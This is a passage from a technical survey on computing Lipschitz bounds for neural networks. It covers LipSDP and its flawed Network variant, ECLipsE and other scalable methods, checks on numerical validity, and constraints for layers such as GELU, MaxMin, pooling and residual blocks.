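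The second experiment used random networks with 100 hidden layers, which were too large for a single SDP. The researchers split each network into pieces of six layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. The product is a valid bound, and different processors can work on the pieces in parallel. But multiplying brings back the weakness of the layer-norm product at each of the roughly 16 joins. Because the weights were random, it is also unclear how well splitting works on trained networks of that depth.

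They measured solving times on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 708 s | 216 s |

On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long when the number of neurons increased sixfold. Using a single multiplier cut the time by only about a third on the largest of these networks, because the matrix stays the same size. For networks split into five-layer pieces, solving time grew roughly in proportion to depth.

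### The error in LipSDP-Network

The 2019 paper proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, with a multiplier for every pair of neurons. This variant was presented as the most accurate of the three, but the bounds it gives can be too small.

The variant relies on every neuron having the same activation function. At any one input, two neurons give two points on the same graph, so the line between those points has a slope between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues applied this reasoning to the changes between two inputs and claimed that

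$$(w_i - w_j)\big[(z_i - z_j) - (w_i - w_j)\big] \ge 0.$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with two ReLU neurons. Suppose the first neuron's input rises from −1 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. Both inputs rise by 1, so $z_1 - z_2 = 0$. The first neuron's output stays at 0 and the second's rises by 1, so $w_1 - w_2 = -1$. The left-hand side is $(-1)(0 + 1) = -1$, which violates the claimed constraint. The matrix form in the paper doubles this to −2. The paper gives the first neuron's starting input as −1.5, which would make the matrix result −3, but the stated result of −2 matches a starting input of −1.

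The original proof fails because it shifts the activation's graph so that each neuron starts at the origin. Neurons that start at different inputs need different shifts, so they no longer have the same activation function after the shift.

Pauli and colleagues also show how badly the resulting bound can fail. Their example is

$$f(x) = -\tanh(-x-1) + \tanh(-x+1) - 0.5,$$

which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons always receive the same input change, so $z_1 = z_2$, and the false constraint reduces to $-(w_1 - w_2)^2 \ge 0$. That would force the neurons' output changes to be equal and the network's output to be constant. With a multiplier of 1 on this constraint, LipSDP-Network accepts any positive $\rho$, however small. A certificate based on it could claim an almost unlimited radius for a network whose output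 clearly varies.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use the false constraint, so they remain valid. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with a diagonal $T$, and so does Fazlyab's 2023 paper with Entesari. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* keeps $T$ diagonal to avoid the counterexample. The pairwise multipliers resemble a class that control theorists use to prove stability when the same nonlinearity appears several times. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) warns that this richer class does not carry over to Lipschitz bounds.

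### Coupled constraints that remain valid

The pairwise constraint is still true for the neurons' values at a single input. If neurons $i$ and $j$ receive $p_i$ and $p_j$, then

$$\big(\phi(p_i) - \phi(p_j)\big)\big[(p_i - p_j) - (\phi(p_i) - \phi(p_j))\big] \ge 0.$$

This is enough to certify one chosen input. The network's output there is known, so the only unknown values belong to the perturbed input. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use such constraints to bound how far the output can move when the perturbation stays within a given radius. They also use the facts that ReLU's output is never negative, is never below its input, and always equals either zero or the input. Their set of constraints includes the pairwise ones as a special case. The dual of the SDP that gives this bound can sometimes confirm that the bound is exact and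 recover the worst perturbation.

A global Lipschitz bound needs constraints on changes between two arbitrary inputs. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove one that does couple pairs of neurons:

$$(z_i - z_j)^2 + 2\,w_i w_j \ge 0.$$

If $z_i$ and $z_j$ have the same sign, so do $w_i$ and $w_j$ unless one is zero, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, $w_i w_j$ is at least $z_i z_j$, so the left-hand side is at least $z_i^2 + z_j^2$. The proof assumes only that the activation's slopes are between 0 and 1, so the constraint also holds for tanh.

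Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe every quadratic constraint that the changes across a layer of ReLUs satisfy. They tested the constraints on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. LipSDP with separate multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and adding the new pairwise constraint did not change it. A computable version of the complete set lowered the bound to 1.1817, which matched the largest ratio of output change to input change among 10 million random pairs of inputs.

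Checking the eight on/off patterns of this network also gives a formal constant of 1.1817. The LipSDP-Neuron bound can therefore exceed the formal constant, here by 6%, and the complete set of constraints removed this excess. For a ReLU network, no set of constraints that ignores the biases can give a valid bound below the formal constant, because suitable biases make any on/off pattern occur at some input.

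The complete set took 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for LipSDP. It requires $4^n$ matrix conditions for $n$ neurons, which is 64 for this network and about a million for one with ten neurons.

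## Computing structured bounds for deep networks

LipSDP's matrix has one row for each input and one for each hidden neuron. The small MNIST network from the earlier comparisons has 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, each with its own multiplier in LipSDP-Neuron, so its matrix is 984 × 984.

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that a standard solver needs on the order of $A^3 + A^2B^2$ operations for an $A \times A$ matrix with $B$ multipliers. With $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, $A$ and $B$ are both about $nm$, so the number of operations grows as $n^4m^4$. On a 12-core laptop, LipSDP-Neuron took 44 seconds for a random network with 10 layers of 80 neurons and 303 seconds for one with 20 layers. With 30 layers, it did not finish within 15 minutes.

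Memory can run out even sooner. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried a standard solver on a small convolutional network for MNIST, whose matrix has 4,021 rows. The solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB.

### Eliminating one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix is *block-tridiagonal*, meaning that its only nonzero blocks are those on the diagonal and those that link neighbouring layers. With 100 blocks in each direction, at most 298 of the 10,000 blocks are nonzero. This structure makes it possible to eliminate the layers one at a time, much as one solves a chain of equations by substitution.

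Divide the LipSDP condition by $\rho$, the square of the Lipschitz bound, and write $S_k = T_k/\rho$ for the rescaled multipliers. The condition becomes

$$\|d\|^2 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w^{k\top} S_k (z^k - w^k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\|W^\ell w^\ell\|^2 \quad \text{for all } d, w^1, \dots, w^\ell.$$

The input change $d$ appears only in the first term and in the first layer's constraint, through $z^1 = W^0 d$. For a given $w^1$, the left-hand side is smallest at $d = W^{0\top} S_1 w^1$. Inserting this value removes $d$ and leaves the term $w^{1\top} M_1 w^1$, where $M_1 = 2S_1 - S_1 W^0 W^{0\top} S_1$. Now $w^1$ appears only in this term and in the second layer's constraint, so the same step eliminates $w^1$. Continuing to the last layer gives the recursion

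$$M_0 = I, \qquad \Gamma_k = W^{k-1} M_{k-1}^{-1} (W^{k-1})^\top, \qquad M_k = 2S_k - S_k \Gamma_k S_k.$$

If every $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{\|\Gamma_{\ell+1}\|}$. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this factorisation is exact for a given set of multipliers.

Every change $w^k$ that the network can produce after layer $k$ satisfies $w^{k\top} M_k w^k \le \|d\|^2$, so the matrix $M_k$ limits how large that change can be in each direction. The later steps use only $M_k$ from the earlier layers, and it has one row per neuron in layer $k$, however many layers come before. As *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out, the memory requirement therefore does not grow with depth.

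### ECLipsE and its closed form

Choosing all the multipliers together would be the original SDP again. ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time. At layer $k$ it already has $M_{k-1}$, and it picks the $S_k$ that makes $\|\Gamma_{k+1}\|$ as small as possible. The square root of this norm bounds how much the network can amplify a change on its way to the inputs of layer $k+1$. The choice is itself a small SDP, which maximises $c = 1/\|\Gamma_{k+1}\|$:

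$$\max_{c,\,S_k}\; c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2S_k - c\,W^{k\top} W^k & S_k W^{k-1} \\ (W^{k-1})^\top S_k & M_{k-1} \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Set $M_0 = I$.
2. For each hidden layer in order, solve the small SDP for $S_k$ and compute $M_k$.
3. After the last hidden layer, compute $\sqrt{\|\Gamma_{\ell+1}\|}$.

With $m$ neurons per layer, each SDP has about $2m$ rows and $m$ multipliers, so the total computation grows as $nm^4$, which is linear in depth. The drawback is that $S_k$ depends on the next weight matrix but on none after it, so multipliers that are best for layer $k+1$ need not be best for the network's output. With a single hidden layer, no later weight matrices are left out, and ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

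*ECLipsE-Fast* uses one multiplier per layer, $S_k = I/\|\Gamma_k\|$, instead of solving an SDP. This choice maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ but does not account for the next weight matrix. The computational complexity falls to $nm^3$.

For the two-neuron network $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$, the calculation fits on one line:

$$\Gamma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \|\Gamma_1\| = 5, \quad M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & -0.08 \\ -0.08 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \|\Gamma_2\| = 5.5.$$

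The bound is $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.345$, compared with 2.081 for LipSDP-Layer and 3.162 for the layer-norm product.

Neither algorithm gives a bound larger than the product of the layer norms. With ECLipsE-Fast's choice, every eigenvalue of $M_k$ is at least $1/\|\Gamma_k\|$, so $\|\Gamma_{k+1}\| \le \|W^k\|^2\,\|\Gamma_k\|$. Multiplying these inequalities across the layers gives the square of the product. That choice is also available in ECLipsE at every layer, so its steps satisfy the same inequality.

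Xu and Sivaranjani tested the algorithms on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. The table shows the bounds, with times in brackets.

| Method | 20 layers of 100 neurons | 50 layers of 40 neurons | 100 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 0.346 | 260.8 | 95.3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 (0.07 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 (210 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | no result |
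| ECLipsE | 0.276 (36 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 57.7 (189 s) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 (789 s) | 137.0 (499 s) | no result |

ECLipsE's bounds stayed within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's wherever the larger SDP finished, and ECLipsE-Fast's stayed equally close to LipSDP-Layer's. So choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosened the bounds very little on these networks. Width remains a problem for ECLipsE. Its time for 50 layers rose from 102 seconds with 100 neurons to 1,387 seconds with 200, and with 300 it did not finish in half an hour. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons.

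The gains over the product of the layer norms are small for such deep networks and shrink with width. At 50 layers and 20 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound was 62% below the product, but with 200 neurons per layer it was 23% below. Independent weights with mean zero would give much larger gains that barely depend on width. The pattern fits weights with a nonzero mean, which make the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers point in nearly the same direction. If that is the explanation, the experiment is good evidence of how closely ECLipsE matches LipSDP, but it understates how much either method can improve on the product when layers are misaligned.

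### Better closed-form bounds

Syed and Hu show that ECLipsE-Fast's multipliers can be replaced by any positive diagonal $S_k$ for which $S_k^{-1} - \tfrac12\Gamma_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, and they derive several formulas that satisfy this condition. The simplest, *ECLipsE-SN*, multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's multipliers by a number $c$ between 0 and 2. In the two-neuron network, $c = 1.52$ lowers the bound from 2.345 to 2.081, the LipSDP-Layer value.

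*ECLipsE-GC* gives each neuron its own multiplier, equal to $c$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of $\Gamma_k$. In the example, these row sums are 6 and 3. The bound is 2.236 with $c = 1$ and 2 with $c = 1.5$, the latter being the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

The best formula varies between networks. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast gave 18.79, ECLipsE-GC gave 18.23, and a third formula, *ECLipsE-Shift*, gave 17.32. On the random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bound of the three, 67.6, closing about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE without solving an SDP. Syed and Hu recommend trying several values of $c$ with each formula and keeping the smallest bound, since all the bounds are valid.

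Rescaling the neurons first can also tighten the bound. For the equivalent network $100\max(0, 0.02x) - \max(0, x)$, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 70.7. If we first apply the best factors from the rescaled product, ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.236 for both versions of the network. By the inequality above, the bound after this rescaling cannot exceed the rescaled product.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the recursion to neurons with different slope ranges, including ranges that do not start at 0. Leaky ReLU, for example, has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The original ECLipsE is still valid for it if one widens the range to $[0, 1]$, but this discards information. The new closed-form variant does the same widening to avoid an SDP, while the two slower variants keep the exact range. The paper uses narrower ranges mainly to certify a limited region of inputs, so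 its comparisons with global methods such as LipSDP are between bounds that cover different sets of inputs.

### Keeping the joint optimisation

*Chordal decomposition* also exploits the block-tridiagonal structure, but still optimises all the layers together. It uses the theorem that a block-tridiagonal matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices with the same property, each covering only two neighbouring layers. A constraint on a matrix with 10,000 rows, in 100 blocks of 100, then becomes 99 constraints on matrices with 200 rows each.

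Each inner diagonal block belongs to two of these constraints, so the solver must also determine how to split it between them. For a block of 100 neurons, the split adds 5,050 unknowns. ECLipsE's recursion avoids them by fixing the split in advance. It assigns $M_k$ to the next constraint and keeps the rest of the block in the current one.

Newton and Papachristodoulou applied chordal decomposition to neural networks in 2021, and Xue and colleagues applied it to LipSDP in 2022. Wang and colleagues report that these methods still cannot handle practical networks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Xue and colleagues' method, Chordal-LipSDP, has a setting $\tau$ that adds constraints between pairs of neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani warn that only $\tau = 0$ is valid, because other values add the false pairwise constraints from LipSDP-Network.

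Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer use dynamic programming, treating layers as time steps. They look for matrices $X_k$ such that $w^{k\top} X_k w^k$ never increases from one layer to the next. If $X_0 = \rho I$ and $X_\ell$ is at least $W^{\ell\top} W^\ell$, chaining these inequalities gives $\|e\|^2 \le \rho\,\|d\|^2$. Each inequality involves only two neighbouring layers.

The method is most useful for convolutions. With the kernel $(1, 1)$, for example, each output depends only on the current entry and the previous one, so the layer can be described by a state that stores one entry at a time. Using this description, with the same multipliers at every position, gives a matrix whose size depends on the kernel and the number of channels but not on the size of the image. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, the matrix can have a few hundred rows instead of 65,536.

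Fully connected layers have no such repetition to exploit. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 tests, the method was as accurate as LipSDP on small networks, and its running time grew linearly with depth. But it did not finish within an hour on 60-layer networks with more than 60 neurons per layer.

### Starting from the product and improving it

*First-order methods* use only gradients, the same tool that trains neural networks, and need far less memory than a standard SDP solver. Wang and colleagues call their version *LipDiff*. It replaces LipSDP's matrix constraint with a penalty and minimises

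$$\zeta + \kappa \max\big(0, \lambda_{\max}(C)\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is twice the Lipschitz bound, $C$ is the constraint matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. The constant $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total squared size of all the signals, computed from the norms of the weights. A violation of size $\lambda$ can therefore make $\zeta$ too small by at most $\kappa\lambda$, which the penalty adds back. Any point in the optimisation gives a valid bound, provided that the eigenvalue is not too low.

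The starting point matters a lot. LipDiff starts from multipliers that reproduce the product of the layer norms, so even a short run should improve on that bound. The table gives bounds for one class score.

| Network | Rows in matrix | Product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) | 5.89 |
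| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) | 2,201.66 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (46 min) | 1,731.82 |

LipDiff's bound was within 2% of LipSDP's on the smallest network and 58% below the product bound on the largest, where the computation took 60 GB of memory. The convolutional results are probably not yet optimal. On the MNIST network, a version that computes eigenvalues exactly reached a bound of 13.08 in about nine minutes.

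LipDiff is less dependable on deep networks. Both ECLipsE papers found that its bound can be worse than the layer-norm product, although Wang and colleagues state that it is always at least as good. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained LipDiff bounds that were 1.7 times the product at 20 layers and 156 times at 30. One likely cause is that $\kappa$ contains products of squared norms, so it can turn a tiny eigenvalue error into a large penalty. Keeping the best value found, including the starting one, would prevent the final bound from exceeding the product.

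### How much LipLT gains

LipLT, the recursive form of loop transformation, needs neither an SDP nor multipliers. With $\ell$ hidden layers it computes $(\ell+1)(\ell+2)/2$ norms, which is 5,151 for 100 hidden layers. ECLipsE-Fast needs only about one norm per layer, but it must also apply the inverse of each $M_k$. LipLT needs only the weights, and power iteration can pass a vector through several layers in turn without forming their product. This makes LipLT convenient for convolutions, although a certificate still needs upper bounds on the norms.

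For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is the root mean square of two quantities, the product of the layers' weight norms and the norm of the product of their weight matrices. The LipLT bound is the arithmetic mean of the same two quantities, so it is never larger than the ECLipsE-Fast bound.

LipLT's gain depends on how much smaller the norm of a product of weight matrices is than the product of their norms. Random-matrix theory gives this ratio for wide square layers with independent, mean-zero normal weights. It is 0.65 for two matrices and 0.38 for three. With ratios computed this way, LipLT's recursion gives a bound that is 44% of the product of the layers' norms for five weight matrices, 16% for ten and 2% for twenty.

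That is a large reduction, but most of the looseness remains. In the random-network model of Haas and colleagues, LipLT lowers the overestimate from a factor of about 2.8 per layer to about 2.3. If the layers are aligned, the combined norms hardly shrink and LipLT tightens the bound very little.

### What splitting a network costs

Splitting a network and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, loses information about direction. In the recursion, a cut after layer $k$ replaces $M_k$ with its smallest eigenvalue times the identity. The bound for the next piece must then cover a change of the largest possible size in every direction, even if the first piece can produce such a change in only one.

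In the earlier example with the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, LipSDP-Neuron gives the exact value of 2 for the whole network, but cutting the network after the activation raises the bound to 6, the product of the layer norms. In a deeper network, 16 cuts that each loosen the bound by 5% together make it 2.2 times as large.

Splitting the network loosened the bound only slightly in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests. For 50 layers of 150 neurons, split LipSDP-Neuron gave a bound of 76% of the layer-norm product in 451 seconds, while ECLipsE gave 74% for the whole network in 388 seconds. The bounds suggest that the layers of these random networks may be nearly aligned, which would explain the small difference. Splitting could loosen the bound much more for networks with misaligned layers.

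Splitting also let Wang and colleagues apply LipDiff to AlexNet, where it reduced the layer-norm product by 73%, making every certified radius 3.7 times as large. But with the same reduction, the AlexNet bound from the section on norm products would still give a radius of less than one millionth at a margin of 5.

### Checking that a computed bound is valid

An SDP solver stops when its answer satisfies the constraints to within a small tolerance, so the matrix may still have a slightly positive eigenvalue where LipSDP allows none. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on that eigenvalue, and let $P_k = \|W^{k-1}\| \cdots \|W^0\|$ be the product of the norms up to layer $k$. If the multipliers are non-negative, the argument behind LipDiff's penalty gives a corrected bound:

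$$L^2 \;\le\; \rho + \varepsilon\,\big(1 + P_1^2 + \dots + P_\ell^2\big).$$

In a shallow network the correction is usually negligible, but in a deep one it may not be. Suppose a solver returns a Lipschitz bound of 10 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and one of the partial products is 10,000. The correction adds at least 100 to $\rho$, which raises the bound to more than 14.

It is usually better to keep only the solver's multipliers and recompute the bound from them:

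1. Replace any zero or negative multiplier with a small positive number, and divide all the multipliers by $\rho$ to get $S_k$.
2. Run the recursion and confirm that each $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues. If one fails, use ECLipsE-Fast's formula for that layer, which always works in exact arithmetic.
3. Compute $\|\Gamma_{\ell+1}\|$ with a method that never underestimates it, and take the square root.

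Xu and Sivaranjani include a similar check and fallback in their 2025 algorithms. They also limit the size of the multipliers, because very large ones make the matrices numerically unstable. These safeguards catch solver failures, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic can still round a slightly negative eigenvalue up to a positive one. A strict certificate needs either interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits for every number, or a proven allowance for rounding in the last two steps.

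For activations with slopes in $[0, 1]$, the program is faulty if its bound falls below the norm of the product of the weight matrices, or below the ratio of output change to input change for any pair of inputs. Passing both tests does not prove that the bound is valid.

### Choosing a method

The published timings suggest the following order of work:

1. Compute the layer-norm product and the norm of the multiplied weight matrices, and stop if they are close.
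2. Rescale the neurons, then run LipLT and the closed-form ECLipsE variants with several values of $c$. Keep the smallest bound. One run of ECLipsE-Fast takes seconds even for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.
3. If the certified radius is still too small, choose a slower method by the network's size:
   - For a matrix of up to about 1,000 rows, solve LipSDP-Neuron directly, which takes about a minute.
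   - For a deeper network with up to about 200 neurons per layer, use ECLipsE. Time one typical layer and multiply by the number of layers to see whether the run will fit the time available.
   - For wider or convolutional networks, use a first-order method that starts from the layer-norm product, or the dynamic-programming method if most layers are convolutions.
4. Split the network only if the chosen method still runs out of time or memory. Use as few cuts as possible, try several positions and keep the smallest result.
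5. Recompute the bound from the multipliers, allow for rounding, and use that number to calculate the certified radius.

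## Layers that do not fit the assumptions

The structured methods assume that a network alternates weight matrices with activations that act on one neuron at a time and never decrease. Most modern networks also contain other layers. A layer can enter the layer-norm product if it has a finite Lipschitz constant, and it can enter an SDP such as LipSDP if its input and output changes always satisfy a known quadratic constraint. The table shows the results of both tests for common layers, leaving out any learned scale factors in the normalisation layers.

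| Layer | Lipschitz constant | Constraint from slopes | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh | 1 | slopes in [0, 1] | LipSDP |
| GELU, SiLU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | 1.129, 1.100 | slopes slightly outside [0, 1] | LipSDP with the exact range |
| Sine | 1 | slopes in [−1, 1] | rescaled product |
| Squared ReLU | none | none | another activation, or a limit on its inputs |
| MaxMin, GroupSort, Householder (sort or mix neurons) | 1 | none per neuron | a constraint for each group |
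| Max pooling | 1 if windows do not overlap | none per neuron | the constraint for sorting |
| Average pooling, frozen batch normalisation | norm of its matrix | not needed | merge with neighbouring weights |
| Residual block | at most 1 + constant of the inner layers | from the inner activations | one SDP for the whole block |
| Layer normalisation | $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | none per neuron | a lower limit on the variance, or centring alone |
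| Dot-product attention | none | none | a limit on token size, or a modified formula |

Any layer with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies at least the constraint $\|w\|^2 \le L^2\|z\|^2$, where $z$ and $w$ are the changes in its whole input and output. This constraint is valid, but it treats the layer as one full block and ignores its structure. A layer without a finite constant can be bounded only if the size of its inputs is limited.

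### Activations with negative slopes

GELU, a common activation in language models, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. It dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so it decreases for some of those inputs. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) lists slopes from −0.129 to 1.129 for GELU and from −0.100 to 1.100 for SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid.

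LipSDP still works if each neuron's constraint uses the exact slope range. Using $[0, 1]$ instead is unsafe. Take the weights of the two-neuron network, replace ReLU with GELU and add biases:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(2x + \sqrt2) - \mathrm{GELU}(x - \sqrt2).$$

At $x = 0$ the first neuron has its steepest slope and the second its most negative one, so $f$ has slope $2 \times 1.129 + 0.129 = 2.387$. LipSDP-Neuron with the range $[0, 1]$ gives a bound of 2 for these weights, which is too low. With the exact range it gives 2.387, compared with 3.387 for the rescaled product and 3.570 for the layer-norm product. The slight loss of monotonicity therefore has little effect on how tight the bound is.

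For sine activations, the slopes fill the whole range from −1 to 1, and the constraint becomes $z^2 - w^2 \ge 0$. After rescaling the multipliers, the SDP condition is

$$\|W^\ell w^\ell\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(z^{k\top} T_k z^k - w^{k\top} T_k w^k\big) \;\le\; \rho\,\|d\|^2.$$

No term multiplies the changes from two different layers together, because $z^{k+1} = W^k w^k$ depends only on $w^k$. The condition therefore splits into one requirement per weight matrix:

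$$\|T_1^{1/2} W^0\| \le \sqrt\rho, \qquad \|T_{k+1}^{1/2} W^k T_k^{-1/2}\| \le 1, \qquad \|W^\ell T_\ell^{-1/2}\| \le 1.$$

Multiplying these gives a rescaled product of at most $\sqrt\rho$. Conversely, any choice of scaling factors gives multipliers that satisfy the condition with $\sqrt\rho$ equal to the rescaled product. The SDP and diagonal scaling therefore give the same bound, so there is no reason to run the slower method.

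That bound is exact for the network $\sin(2x) - \sin(x)$, which has a rescaled product of 3 and a slope of $2 + 1 = 3$ at $x = \pi$. For other networks, the bound can be useless. Kuang and colleagues prove that some sine networks have a layer-norm product that grows with their width, even though their true constant is zero. For example, the two-neuron network $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$ is always zero, but its rescaled product is 2.

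Squared ReLU, $\max(0, x)^2$, has slope $2x$ for positive $x$, so it has no Lipschitz constant unless its input is bounded. An activation with a jump has no Lipschitz constant on any interval that contains the jump, however small.

### Activations that sort or mix neurons

*MaxMin* sorts neurons in pairs, with the larger value first, and *GroupSort* sorts larger groups. Designers favor these activations for networks with small Lipschitz constants because, unlike ReLU, they do not shrink gradients.

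No slope range for single neurons can describe sorting activations such as MaxMin, which puts the larger of two inputs first. If the inputs move from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the outputs move from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the second neuron's output rises by 1 although its input stays the same. The output pair moves a distance of 1.41, less than the input pair's 2, and sorting always has Lipschitz constant 1.

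One can write MaxMin using ReLU and then apply LipSDP:

$$\mathrm{MaxMin}(x_1, x_2) = \big(x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2),\;\; x_2 - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)\big).$$

When MaxMin is written with two ReLUs, LipSDP gives a valid but loose bound. It lets both ReLUs have slope 1 at once, although their inputs, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, cannot both be positive. With those slopes, raising $x_1$ by 1 raises both outputs by 1, so the best bound LipSDP can give for MaxMin alone is $\sqrt2$, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Over ten layers, that error could multiply the bound by 32.

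*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* uses two facts about sorting instead. It never lengthens a change, and it preserves the sum of each group. For one pair, the resulting constraint is

$$\lambda\big(\|z\|^2 - \|w\|^2\big) + \gamma\big[(z_1 + z_2)^2 - (w_1 + w_2)^2\big] \ge 0,$$

with $\lambda \ge 0$. The other multiplier, $\gamma$, may have either sign, because the bracket is always zero.

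The two-neuron network shows what $\gamma$ adds when MaxMin replaces ReLU. The network becomes $\max(2x, x) - \min(2x, x) = |x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layer norms is still 3.162. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$, the constraint simplifies to $(z_1 - z_2)^2 \ge (w_1 - w_2)^2$, where $z_1 - z_2$ is the input change and $w_1 - w_2$ is the output change, so the bound is exactly 1.

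The *Householder* activation generalises MaxMin. For a unit vector $v$, it replaces $v^\top x$, the component of the input along $v$, with its absolute value and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. MaxMin is the case $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The constraint has the same form as MaxMin's, but uses the part of the change perpendicular to $v$ instead of the sum.

The paper reports tests of the new constraints on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The sampled values come from the steepest gradient found among 200,000 random inputs, so they are lower bounds.

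| Network | Sampled | New constraints | Rewritten with ReLU | Layer-norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536 | 24,271 | not reported | 74,167 |

The rewritten version gives a worse bound than the plain product in every row where both are available. The new constraints lower the product by 4% for the shallowest network and by 67% for the deepest, where the computation took five minutes. On the smallest network, the resulting bound is within 3% of the formal constant, 22.02. At 18 layers, the bound is still 45 times the sampled value, though sampling may have missed much steeper regions.

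### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small window with one number. *Average pooling* is linear. Averaging four values has norm 1/2, so a 2 × 2 average-pooling layer with non-overlapping windows halves the product of the layer norms.

*Max pooling* keeps the largest value in each window. This maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any entry, so the layer's constant is 1 if the windows do not overlap. If each entry can belong to up to $q$ windows, changing one entry can alter $q$ outputs, and the constant rises to $\sqrt q$. AlexNet uses 3 × 3 windows with a stride of two pixels, so an entry can belong to up to four windows and the constant is 2.

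Max pooling is equivalent to sorting each window and keeping only the largest value, so an SDP can handle it with the GroupSort constraint. If windows overlap, a linear step first copies each shared entry once per window. Pauli and colleagues also include max pooling in their dynamic-programming method.

### Residual blocks

A *residual block* uses a *skip connection* to add its input $x$ to $\phi(x)$, so its output is $x + \phi(x)$. The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants, so the block's constant is at most $1 + L_\phi$. Luo and colleagues extend this to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the results. A stack of $N$ blocks has $2^N$ paths, but multiplying the factors $1 + L_\phi$ gives the same total. If every $L_\phi$ is 1, 50 blocks give a bound of about $10^{15}$.

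Adding the constants can badly overestimate a single block. Consider the block that Brau and colleagues list as the convex potential layer:

$$h(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\, W \max(0,\, W^\top x + b).$$

The inner layers have a constant of at most $\frac{2}{\|W\|^2} \cdot \|W\| \cdot \|W\| = 2$, so the norm bound is 3. The true constant is at most 1. To prove it, let $d$ be the change in the input, $z = W^\top d$ the change in the neurons' inputs, $w$ the change in their outputs, and $g = \|W\|$. The change in the block's output is $e = d - \frac{2}{g^2} W w$, and expanding its squared length gives

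$$\|e\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - \frac{4}{g^2}\, z \cdot w + \frac{4}{g^4}\,\|Ww\|^2 \;\le\; \|d\|^2 - \frac{4}{g^2}\, w \cdot (z - w) \;\le\; \|d\|^2.$$

The first inequality uses $\|Ww\| \le g\|w\|$. The second is the ReLU constraint, $w_i(z_i - w_i) \ge 0$, added over the neurons.

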